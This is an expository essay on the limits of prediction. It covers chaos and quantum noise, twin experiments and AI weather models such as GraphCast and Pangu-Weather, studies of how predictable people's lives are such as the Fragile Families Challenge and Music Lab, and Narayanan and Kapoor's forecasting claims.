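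The argument could still work if quantum noise also affects how hard people toss. A coin that makes 20 turns will make an extra half turn if its speed and spin each increase by just over 1 percent. People's tosses probably vary by more than that, but nobody has measured how much of the variation comes from molecular noise and how much from posture, fatigue or habit, which a machine could observe. The same-side bias found in coin-tossing experiments shows that the starting position slightly influences the result, but the remaining variation would look the same whether it came from quantum noise or ordinary changes in the toss.

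Quantum noise is less likely to affect the result in roulette once the ball is moving. The calculation used for billiard balls implies that a 7-gram ball with a radius of one centimetre would have to bounce about 14 times, five centimetres apart, before its own quantum uncertainty mattered. A ball that settles after a few bounces would not reach that number, although sharp edges between the pockets could amplify errors faster than the calculation assumes. Quantum noise in the croupier's nerves might matter more before the spin. The best possible predictions could therefore be much less accurate for someone who has to bet before the croupier releases the ball than for someone who can watch it first.

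The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample to Albrecht and Phillips's broader claim. The digit is fixed, but someone who has not calculated it can reasonably give each possible value a one-in-ten chance. Albrecht and Phillips reply that such a bet is fair only if nobody chose the digit's position with its value in mind, and that quantum noise in the chooser's brain ensures this. Their reply explains why a long series of such bets would be fair, but the uncertainty about any particular digit comes only from not having calculated it, which a computer can do in about a second.

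## Weather forecasting: simulations and AI models compared

Weather services check their forecasts every day against the weather that follows, so they have unusually good evidence about how far ahead anyone can predict. Meteorologists have long held that day-to-day weather cannot be usefully forecast more than about two weeks ahead. In 2026 two researchers challenged that limit with AI forecasts that stayed useful for almost a month, but they had used the later weather to prepare those forecasts. Other researchers have found that AI weather models lack the process that is thought to cause the limit.

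To score a forecast, meteorologists often use the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This is roughly 5.5 kilometres up, and the ridges and troughs at that level steer storms. They subtract the seasonal average from both the forecast map and the map of what happened, then calculate the correlation r between the two. A perfect forecast has an r of 1, and by convention a forecast is useful if r is at least 0.6.

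One way to understand this threshold is to compare a forecast with simply quoting the seasonal average. Let σ² be the mean squared departure of the weather from that average. If a forecast's departures are as large as the real ones, its mean squared error is

2(1 − r)σ².

Always predicting the seasonal average gives a mean squared error of σ², so the forecast does better only if r is above 0.5. When r is 0.6, the forecast's mean squared error is 20 percent lower than that of the seasonal average.

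### Where the two-week figure comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week forecasting limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues on the feasibility of observing the whole atmosphere. Errors doubled in five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and Charney's group extrapolated from this to a limit of about two weeks. Most people credit the limit to Lorenz, who argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies spread to large ones within a fixed time.

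An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in 14 days. Forecasts would fail after two weeks if the starting errors were a seventh as large as the weather's normal variation. Each halving of the starting errors would add five days, so the two-week limit depends on how well people can measure the atmosphere.

Lorenz's argument produces a fixed limit, but his 1969 model leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms outside the tropics. According to Vonich and Hakim, Lorenz later acknowledged the criticism that these omissions make the model unsuitable for calculating the real atmosphere's limit. The best estimates now come from much more detailed simulations.

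### Running one model twice

Researchers cannot rerun the real atmosphere, so they run a model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how quickly the runs diverge. In these twin experiments, they treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast. The forecast model is therefore perfect by definition, and any disagreement comes from the small difference at the start.

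Falko Judt ran twin experiments in 2018 and 2020 with global models detailed enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. In the mid-latitudes, the differences between the two runs stopped growing after about 17 days, when they had no more in common than two randomly chosen days from the same season. In the tropics, some predictability remained after 20 days. Encyclopedia.pub also cites a 2021 estimate of 20 to 22 days for Indian monsoon rainfall.

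In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts by roughly five days, to about 15 days. A further tenfold reduction would probably add much less, and Selz and Craig explain why in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). Errors as large as today's grow at about the same rate in weather patterns of every size. Much smaller errors first grow extremely fast in storm clouds, where rising moist air releases heat, and then spread to larger patterns. This second process, which Selz and Craig call the butterfly effect, takes over once starting errors fall to 10 or 20 percent of their present size.

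Selz and Craig's follow-up paper, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describes how two nearly identical runs diverge. Their clouds lose all resemblance within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air carry the differences outwards, and the Earth's rotation organises them into larger swirls. After about two weeks, even the patterns that span the planet no longer match.

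A twin experiment measures how predictable the model is, and the atmosphere may be more or less predictable. The result depends on the model's level of detail. Selz and Craig ran ICON, a physics-based weather model, with grid points 20 kilometres apart and again with them 2.5 kilometres apart. After three days, the energy of the differences between runs was about four times as large on the fine grid. The fine-grid experiment took 1.3 million processor-hours for five three-day runs from a single date. Other physics-based models also give limits of two to three weeks, but they use similar equations and could share errors.

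### How good forecasts are now

According to a 2015 review by Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet, forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. At that pace, gaining the five days that Zhang and colleagues consider possible would take about 50 years.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a record of the global atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructed from past observations and a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at a given time, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. In 2023 GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the leading physics-based system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting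 problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026).

Weather services now use AI models every day. ECMWF has run its own, called AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since February 2025, and *AICON* (2026) describes one at the German Weather Service. AI models have not made forecasts useful for weeks longer. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather on one start date a month in 2020 and 2021 and found that its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. AI models are also less reliable when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models still did better on record-breaking extremes.

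AI models have already passed one supposed limit. Researchers once tried to forecast by looking for a past day that closely resembled the present and assuming that the weather would develop in the same way. One estimate was that this method would need about 10³⁰ years of records, because the whole atmosphere so rarely repeats itself. AI models, which don't need a match for the whole globe, do well with about 40 years. A neural network learns how patterns change, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that it can apply what it has learned from events in one region to similar events elsewhere.

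### Starting states tuned with hindsight

Forecasts fail partly because the estimated starting state is wrong and partly because the model is wrong. Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead GraphCast could forecast from the best possible starting state. They used a small version of the model, with grid points one degree apart, or about 110 kilometres at the equator. For each start date, they ran a forecast from the ERA5 estimate and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the forecast's error and adjusted it slightly to reduce that error. This method, gradient descent, repeats the step

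x → x − η ∂L/∂x,

where x is the starting state, L is the forecast's squared error and η controls the size of each adjustment.

The researchers first tuned the starting state so that the forecast matched the next two days of weather, then extended the period three days at a time. Matching the whole period at once would have been harder, because small changes in the starting state have complicated effects many days later. Each tuning took about four hours on one AI chip.

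The researchers tuned 732 starting states, two for each day of 2020, so that the forecasts would match the next 14 days of weather. For 61 of the forecasts, they also tuned the starting state to match 32 days, using higher-precision arithmetic. They then tested whether the 732 tuned states would also improve forecasts from a different model, Pangu-Weather.

| Forecasts | Later weather used for tuning | Result |
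|---|---|---|
| 732 with GraphCast | 14 days | Error 86% lower at day 10, with no advantage left by about day 30 |
| 61 with GraphCast | 32 days | Useful to day 27.5, with measurable skill to day 33 |
| 732 with Pangu-Weather | 14 days, in GraphCast | Error 21% lower at day 4, compared with 62% in GraphCast |

Tuning reduced the ten-day forecast error on every date, by 77 to 91 percent. It changed the starting states only slightly. Temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up typically changed by 0.3 degrees, and east–west winds about 12 kilometres up by 0.4 metres a second. These changes are about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate evidence from weather balloons suggests that ERA5 underestimates part of this circulation.

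Vonich and Hakim also checked whether the forecasts had improved only because they were blurrier, since a smooth map can have a low squared error without predicting any storms. Most variables in the forecasts varied about as much as in the real weather, so blurring does not explain the improvement. The method also worked on 12 start dates from a different reconstruction of past weather, which GraphCast had not trained on.

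The skill at 33 days is very small. The correlation r for the 500-hectopascal height is close to 0.32, the lowest value that counts as statistically significant in a sample of this size. Even if a forecaster shrinks the forecast's departures from the seasonal average by the best amount, the mean squared error is (1 − r²)σ², only about 10 percent less than the σ² of the seasonal average alone. The result at 27.5 days, where r is still 0.6, is much more impressive.

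### What hindsight can and cannot show

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the tuning used the weather they were meant to predict. Similarly, finding a starting number that makes a random-number program reproduce 20 past coin tosses would not mean that the tosses had been predictable.

In a more difficult test, Vonich and Hakim adjusted two successive states of the atmosphere so that GraphCast's forecasts were a good match to as many as 128 later states. GraphCast could hardly have followed the real weather so closely if its representation of large-scale weather were badly wrong. The results show that, for 2020 at least, the model could produce useful forecasts for nearly four weeks from some starting states, but not that anyone could have identified those states without knowing the later weather.

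Chaos makes the tuning possible but also makes the right starting state hard to find in advance. When GraphCast is run twice from slightly different starting states, the differences eventually double about once a day. Thirty doublings multiply a difference by a billion, so an extremely fine adjustment can steer the model's weather a month later. This is why Vonich and Hakim needed the more precise arithmetic. If the atmosphere amplifies errors at a similar rate, no instrument could measure it precisely enough to supply the same adjustments.

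The results are also compatible with a two-week limit counted from the last weather used in the tuning. The forecasts tuned on 14 days of weather lost their advantage near day 30, about 16 days after the tuning data ended. Those tuned on 32 days had measurable skill for only one day after their data ended.

A forecaster could apply the average adjustment in advance, because it does not depend on the date. When Vonich and Hakim added it to the original starting states, the error fell by only 1 or 2 percent. The rest of each adjustment was specific to that day's weather and had mostly changed a day or two later, so reusing it for the next day's forecast would help little.

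The smaller improvement in Pangu-Weather suggests that much of the tuning compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. In a 2024 study of a single heatwave, the same researchers found that tuned states helped both models about equally, and concluded that model error mattered little. Their larger sample contradicts that conclusion. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the tuned states, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times, has no input for vertical wind and uses a finer grid.

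The tuning could also be exploiting quirks of the neural network, much as tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Vonich and Hakim think this unlikely, partly because attackers make such changes to increase a model's error, while their method reduces it. That argument is weak, since attackers can also choose a wrong answer and move the network's output closer to it. The realistic pattern of the adjustments and the improvement in Pangu-Weather's forecasts are better evidence that the tuning corrected some real errors. But the test on Pangu-Weather covered only the first 14 days, so the evidence for skill beyond two weeks comes from GraphCast alone.

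### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig had already found in 2023 that tiny errors grow much more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in ICON, a physics-based model. They started five runs of each model on 26 June 2021, a day with many storms over North America. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. After three days, the energy of the wind differences had grown by a factor of 3.1 in Pangu-Weather. The energy was about 100,000 times larger in ICON. Since energy depends on the square of speed, the wind differences themselves were about 300 times smaller in Pangu-Weather.

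If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. With starting errors as large as today's, however, the two models behaved similarly. Pangu-Weather's differences after three days had about half the energy of ICON's. The missing effect therefore matters little for current forecasts, but it makes Pangu-Weather a poor guide to how much forecasts would improve with better measurements.

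In a 2026 paper, Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with six AI models, including GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based model of large-scale flow with a neural network. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors did not grow quickly. In others they did, but numerical noise in the calculations caused the growth, and some of these models behaved differently on another type of processor. The models' size and design made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspect that the training data is the cause.

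Both studies used a single start date, but a separate study supports their findings. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes how a team led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon compared GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, with ECMWF's forecasts throughout 2021. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), that study suggests that differences between GenCast's forecasts grow too slowly in the largest and smallest weather patterns.

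Chen and colleagues compared 50 five-day forecasts, again starting on 26 June 2021, from each of four models built to produce ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger patterns over time, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors.

Their data clearly support that conclusion only for NeuralGCM-ENS. In patterns about 400 kilometres across, the differences between its forecasts started with less than a tenth of the energy they had in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and they did not catch up. In the other three models, the differences at that scale were already near their maximum, so they could not grow quickly. A test with much smaller starting differences would be needed to tell whether these models can produce fast growth.

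### Why coarse data might help

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of AI forecasts have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast processes, such as the growth of individual clouds. A model can still learn the average effect of clouds on larger weather patterns, but it does not learn how quickly errors in clouds grow.

They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates a simplified atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. Because they knew the equations exactly, they could control how much of the system went into the training data. They used the same network design throughout.

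Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Their errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. When the training data included every variable at every time step, errors grew quickly, and the forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.

The researchers also trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction smooths out small differences going forwards and so magnifies them in reverse. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, errors grow about 16 times faster backwards than forwards. Yet a network trained on ERA5 produced useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. In Lorenz 96, networks trained on complete data lacked this ability. The coarse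 ERA5 data apparently leave out much of what makes the atmosphere irreversible.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a test on real weather using Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that step forwards by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. They ran each network on its own. With daily steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With hourly steps, small errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

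The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days could also be due to accumulated error, since every step adds some and the hourly network takes 24 steps to cover a day, while the daily network takes one. Pangu-Weather's designers use the short-step networks only to fill the gaps between daily forecasts because those networks are less accurate. The Lorenz 96 experiments are better evidence for the role of coarse data, since the researchers also varied what the data included without changing the time step.

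Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the hourly network reproduces the real butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, early errors grow fastest where it is raining, but the network's errors do not always do so. The network also generates too much small-scale variation and can behave unrealistically near the poles.

### Do small errors matter in the real atmosphere?

Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in clouds may only weakly affect large-scale weather. If so, AI models would lose little by leaving out the butterfly effect, and the atmosphere might be predictable more than two weeks ahead. Selz and Craig regard the absence of the effect as a failure of the AI models, because simulations based on the laws of fluid motion produce it.

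The Lorenz 96 experiments favour Selz and Craig's interpretation. The Lorenz 96 system has a butterfly effect, but networks trained on coarse data from it do not reproduce it. GraphCast's lack of a butterfly effect is therefore no evidence that the atmosphere lacks one. The experiments also show that a network can forecast well without reproducing the effect, so accurate AI forecasts are not strong evidence against it.

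Physics-based models have weaknesses too. They approximate many small processes, and nobody has been able to follow a disturbance in the real atmosphere from a single cloud to a weather pattern thousands of kilometres across. Because these models agree with one another, two to three weeks is the best current estimate of the forecasting limit, but this estimate is less secure than a limit derived directly from physical law.

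Real forecasts could settle much of the disagreement. If researchers learned to find improved starting states using only the observations available at the time, and their forecasts then stayed useful for four weeks, the two-week limit would be wrong for large-scale weather. Vonich and Hakim leave the problem of finding such states to future research. Even forecasts like these would tell us little about individual thunderstorms, which are too small for the grid Vonich and Hakim used.

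A superintelligence could improve on today's forecasts by extracting a better starting state from existing observations, correcting faults in the models and choosing where to put new instruments. If Zhang and colleagues are right, reducing errors in the starting state to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts in the mid-latitudes by about five days. Beyond that, because of the butterfly effect, further gains in precision would extend forecasts by less and less.

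### Forecasting odds and averages

The two-week limit applies to forecasts of the weather on a particular day. As in other chaotic systems, averages and probabilities can remain predictable for longer. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found in 2015 that ensemble forecasts had some skill up to about 23 days ahead. When many forecasts put a storm in different places, averaging them removes most of the storm and leaves the broad features they share, such as a region likely to be warmer than usual.

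Ensembles also supply probabilities. A power company can use a forecast that the chance of freezing on a particular day three weeks away has risen from 10 to 30 percent, even though it may not be able to find out whether that day will be freezing. Such a forecast is reliable only if the ensemble spreads out at the right speed. Chen and colleagues found that in all four AI models, the spread grew realistically over five days for patterns thousands of kilometres across. If measurements became much more precise, an ensemble from a model without the butterfly effect would spread out too slowly and make its users overconfident.

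AI models make much larger ensembles practical because their forecasts take much less computation. In the 2023 comparison, Selz and Craig needed 16 processor-hours for each Pangu-Weather experiment and 2,900 for each ICON experiment on a similar grid. A larger ensemble gives better estimates of the chance of rare events if the model represents those events realistically.

Slow changes in the ocean allow forecasts of seasonal averages much further ahead. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, alters the odds of drought and heavy rain in many countries, and forecasters can often predict it several months ahead. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, as much as a month ahead. Farmers need to know roughly when the rains will start to decide when to plant, and this can be predictable even when daily rainfall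 is not.

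## Studies of how predictable people's lives and choices are

Meteorologists can estimate the limits of weather prediction by running a model twice and measuring how the runs diverge. Nobody has equations that describe a person's life, so social scientists use other methods to estimate how well people's behavior can be predicted at best. The table lists four of these methods.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
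|---|---|---|
| Many teams, same data | Researchers compete to predict outcomes that the organizers keep hidden | Richer data or a better method might score higher |
| Parallel worlds | Experimenters run the same situation several times and measure how much the results differ | Few situations are small enough to repeat |
| Entropy of past behaviour | Researchers measure how irregular a record is and calculate the best possible rate of correct guesses | Information outside the record could help |
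| Simulation with perfect knowledge | Researchers build a model that includes chance and let the forecaster know everything else | The answer depends on how much chance they put in |

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest used the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, formerly called Fragile Families, which follows children born in large American cities around 2000. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton, and his colleagues gave 160 teams thousands of survey answers about 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been through an eviction, a layoff or job training.

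The organizers scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. A weather forecast at the usual threshold of usefulness, with a correlation of 0.6, would score at most 0.36.

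The best predictions, published in 2020, had R² scores of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), so a score of 0.2 means errors about 11 percent smaller than those from predicting the average for everyone, and a score of 0.05 means errors only 2.5 percent smaller. An expert's model with four variables did almost as well as the winners, and every team tended to predict poorly for the same families.

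Forecasts of the yes-or-no outcomes can be useful even when they score low. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* gives the rates in the training data as 21 percent for layoff, 23 percent for job training and 6 percent for eviction. If half of all families had a 2 percent risk of eviction and the other half a 10 percent risk, a forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would score only 0.03. That forecaster could still direct help to the families who were five times as likely to need it.

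The six outcomes could also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

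The complicated models added little even where predictions were good. For the median outcome, they beat a model with a single variable by 0.01. For height, they beat it by about 0.3, but most of that gain disappeared when Cantrell and colleagues added one more variable to the simple model, the child's height percentile at age nine. They tested only established methods and have so far used half of the families, keeping the rest for a final check.

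Parents were more predictable than their children, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02 for the children. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in science, where predictions are much less accurate for junior researchers' careers than for senior researchers' careers.

### Where the unexplained part comes from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why the predictions failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best prediction. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separates irreducible error from learning error. Irreducible error here is the variation in outcomes among people who gave identical answers to every question. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome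 for those people.

The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after age nine, when the last survey answers were collected. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and played video games. Nobody had asked about some earlier circumstances, such as the elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning. Other questions were too coarse. One girl described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", but her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

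Learning error was probably large too. Teams had about 13,000 variables but could learn from the grades of only 2,121 children. Even if an expert could narrow the variables to 1,000 and rule out everything except simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers.

These stories show how predictions can fail, but not how much each cause contributes. The families knew how things had turned out, and people can usually find a reason for an outcome in hindsight. To partly guard against this, Lundberg and colleagues had each conversation led by an interviewer who did not know the child's grades.

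Extra information could remove some of the error classed as irreducible, as a film of a coin toss could. For example, a machine might notice the video games in the first week of term. Yan and Rahal (2024) make this objection in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* and argue that nobody can know when all the reducible error has gone. They conclude that researchers should make only tentative claims about how predictable things are with current data and technology.

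Yan and Rahal's objection is right about surveys. An R² of 0.2 shows that 160 teams could predict little from these answers with so few families to learn from. It doesn't set a limit for a machine that has data from ten million families, medical records or daily conversations with the child. The objection is weaker against experiments that repeat the event itself.

### The same songs in eight worlds

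Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran an experiment known as Music Lab, published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On a website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

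The same song could do much better in one world than in another, so quality alone did not determine success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which came first in one world and fortieth in another. When the experimenters made the download counts more prominent by listing songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable. A few early downloads could attract more listeners, whose downloads attracted still more. A later experiment with 2,930 other participants gave similar results.

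Experiments with parallel worlds measure the limits of prediction directly, while a forecasting contest gives only indirect evidence of them. If a song gets 2 percent of downloads in half of the worlds and 6 percent in the other half, the best forecast before the start is 4 percent, which will be off by two percentage points every time. More research on the song cannot improve this forecast, because the song is identical in every world, including any qualities that nobody has thought to measure.

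This experiment comes much closer to demonstrating irreducible uncertainty than a low score on a survey does, but it does not fully do so, because the worlds contained different people, who arrived in a different order. A machine that knew each visitor's taste and arrival time might have foreseen which songs would get the early downloads. The experiment therefore shows a limit only on predictions based on knowledge of the songs and of the audience in general. The effect may also be larger or smaller in real markets, where advertising, radio and friends all influence what people hear.

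### How far a post will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, put the same idea into a formula. Let S be a product's success and Q everything stable about it, which they call skill. Then the highest possible score is

R² = 1 − E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S),

where Var(S | Q) is the variation in success among products of equal skill, which they call luck. Music Lab could observe that variation by running each song eight times. A post on Twitter runs only once, so they had to estimate the ceiling in other ways.

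Researchers tried to predict how often each of 852 million posts containing web links would be shared, using only information available before the post appeared. The content of a post explained almost nothing, with an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2, and adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42. On a subset of posts with complete data, the best model, which combined all of this information, reached 0.48, only slightly better than past success alone.

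Martin and colleagues infer from this plateau that much of the unexplained variation is luck. The inference is weak because their models represented a post's content by crude measures such as its website and topic. A modern language model can read the post itself and might detect a joke or a scandal that those measures miss.

Their second approach was to simulate posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users. Each user who shares a post has a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbour. A forecaster who knows the network, the starting user and the post's exact appeal can do much better than the models did on real data, but only if all posts are about equally appealing. A small error in judging appeal, or slightly more variety among posts, substantially lowers the best achievable accuracy. The simulation shows that a spreading process can amplify small errors, as chaotic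 systems do, but not how much of real sharing is luck, because it assumes that each step is random.

Forecasters do better once a post has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) reports strong results in predicting whether posts that have already reached a certain number of shares will exceed the typical final size for such posts. By then, though, much of the luck has already happened. Such forecasts help an advertiser who can move money to a campaign that is taking off, but they don't help a songwriter choose which song to record.

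### Where someone will be next

The highest figures for human predictability come from phone records. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, calculated that an ideal algorithm could predict people's whereabouts up to 93 percent of the time. They started from the entropy S of a person's next location, given the sequence of earlier ones. If a person visits N places and a forecaster is right with probability Π, then the highest possible Π satisfies

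S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H is the entropy formula for a loaded coin. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second is the uncertainty about which of the other places is correct when the guess is wrong. For someone with 50 places and an entropy of 0.8 bits, the formula gives about 93 percent.

Simple methods can get close to such ceilings. In *Approaching the Limit of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues calculated a maximum predictability of 88 percent for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. Models that predict the next place from the preceding ones were right 87 percent of the time on trajectories the study classes as stationary and 95 percent on the others. The 95 percent figure exceeds the calculated maximum, so that maximum is evidently not a hard limit for every group. *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human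 Mobility and Life*, using smartphone data, reports 78 percent for the best of four methods.

Much of the success in predicting people's locations comes from people staying put. Someone who changes places four times a day is in the same place as an hour earlier about 20 hours out of 24, so predicting "no change" is right 83 percent of the time. With 15-minute intervals it is right 96 percent of the time, though the person is no more predictable. *From A to B* (2016), which tracked 604 people by GPS, therefore separates predicting where someone will be in the next interval from predicting where they will go next. Dividing the map into smaller areas also lowers the maximum possible accuracy.

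These results are consistent with the Fragile Families Challenge. A person repeats the trip to work hundreds of times, which gives a model plenty of examples, and the forecast covers an hour or less. A child turns 15 only once, and the Challenge's forecasts had to reach six years past the last survey answer. The entropy ceiling applies only to forecasts based on past locations. A machine that could read the person's calendar might exceed it, particularly on days when they do something new.

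### Lives as text

Newer AI models treat a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish government registers, which record changes in health, education, work, income and address day by day. It predicted early death and some aspects of personality much better than earlier models. This shows that the earlier models had missed something in the data, but not how close life2vec comes to the limit of what can be predicted. Accuracy alone wouldn't show that either, because most middle-aged people survive the next few years, so a forecaster who predicts survival for everyone is nearly always right without identifying anyone at risk.

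*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on long-running surveys. Given a person's history up to a random point, it correctly predicts both the next event and the age at which it happens 35.3 percent of the time, about three times as often as the next-best deep-learning model. Many of these events, such as finishing school, follow a common timetable. Predicting the next event is also easier than predicting a particular outcome six years ahead, because the next event is often close in time.

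Better inputs may matter more than better models. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, published in 2025, used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 had written as children. Language models extracted information from these essays that a conventional survey would have missed. This information predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as or better than genetic data or teachers' assessments. The results come from one generation in one country and may not apply to children today.

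### Who will have a child

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of these methods so far. In this contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering nearly 6 million.

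The organizers scored predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Forecast | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have a child | Not available | 0.64 |
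| Language model trained on life histories | 0.57 | Not tested |
| Life2vec-type model | 0.57 | Not tested |
| Best model, based on decision trees | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The basic demographic model is a weak baseline, because predicting that everyone would have a child scores higher, at 0.26 with the registers and 0.36 with the survey. Stated intentions are a much stronger baseline, and the best survey model beat them only modestly. That model's score may also be inflated, since it was the best of 69 entries on a test group of just 395 people.

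More data of the same kind would probably not help much. The register model improved little beyond about 100,000 training cases, and all five leading register models missed the same 21 percent of people who had a child. The register data lacked a question about what people wanted, and having millions of detailed records did not make up for that. When the organizers added the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68, so each source contained information that the other lacked.

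To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose decision to try for a child depended entirely on their age, partnership and intentions. Chance determined the month of conception, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and whether contraception failed. A forecaster who knew everything except these chance events scored between 0.86 and 0.96. The lower scores come from simulations in which failed contraception caused 17 percent of births, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, and the higher scores come from simulations in which it caused 1 percent.

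The true ceiling could be above or below this range. Medical tests or genetic data might raise it by showing who will conceive easily. But the simulated people never change their minds, separate or delay, and some of these events may be as hard to foresee as the month of conception, which would lower it. The ceiling also applies only to forecasts made at the end of 2020. A machine that could update its forecast would not have to predict when a couple would conceive, because a pregnancy test would detect the pregnancy months before the birth.

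## AI against people in forecasting and persuasion contests

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two tasks at which they thought people were already close to the best possible performance. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans worked in teams and especially when they had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

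Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting and persuasion both have a high irreducible error and that people perform "essentially near that limit". If an AI clearly beat the best people, it would show that they had not been near the limit. A draw is harder to interpret, because the AI may have reached the limit or may just be passing the human level as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction is imprecise, since they do not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

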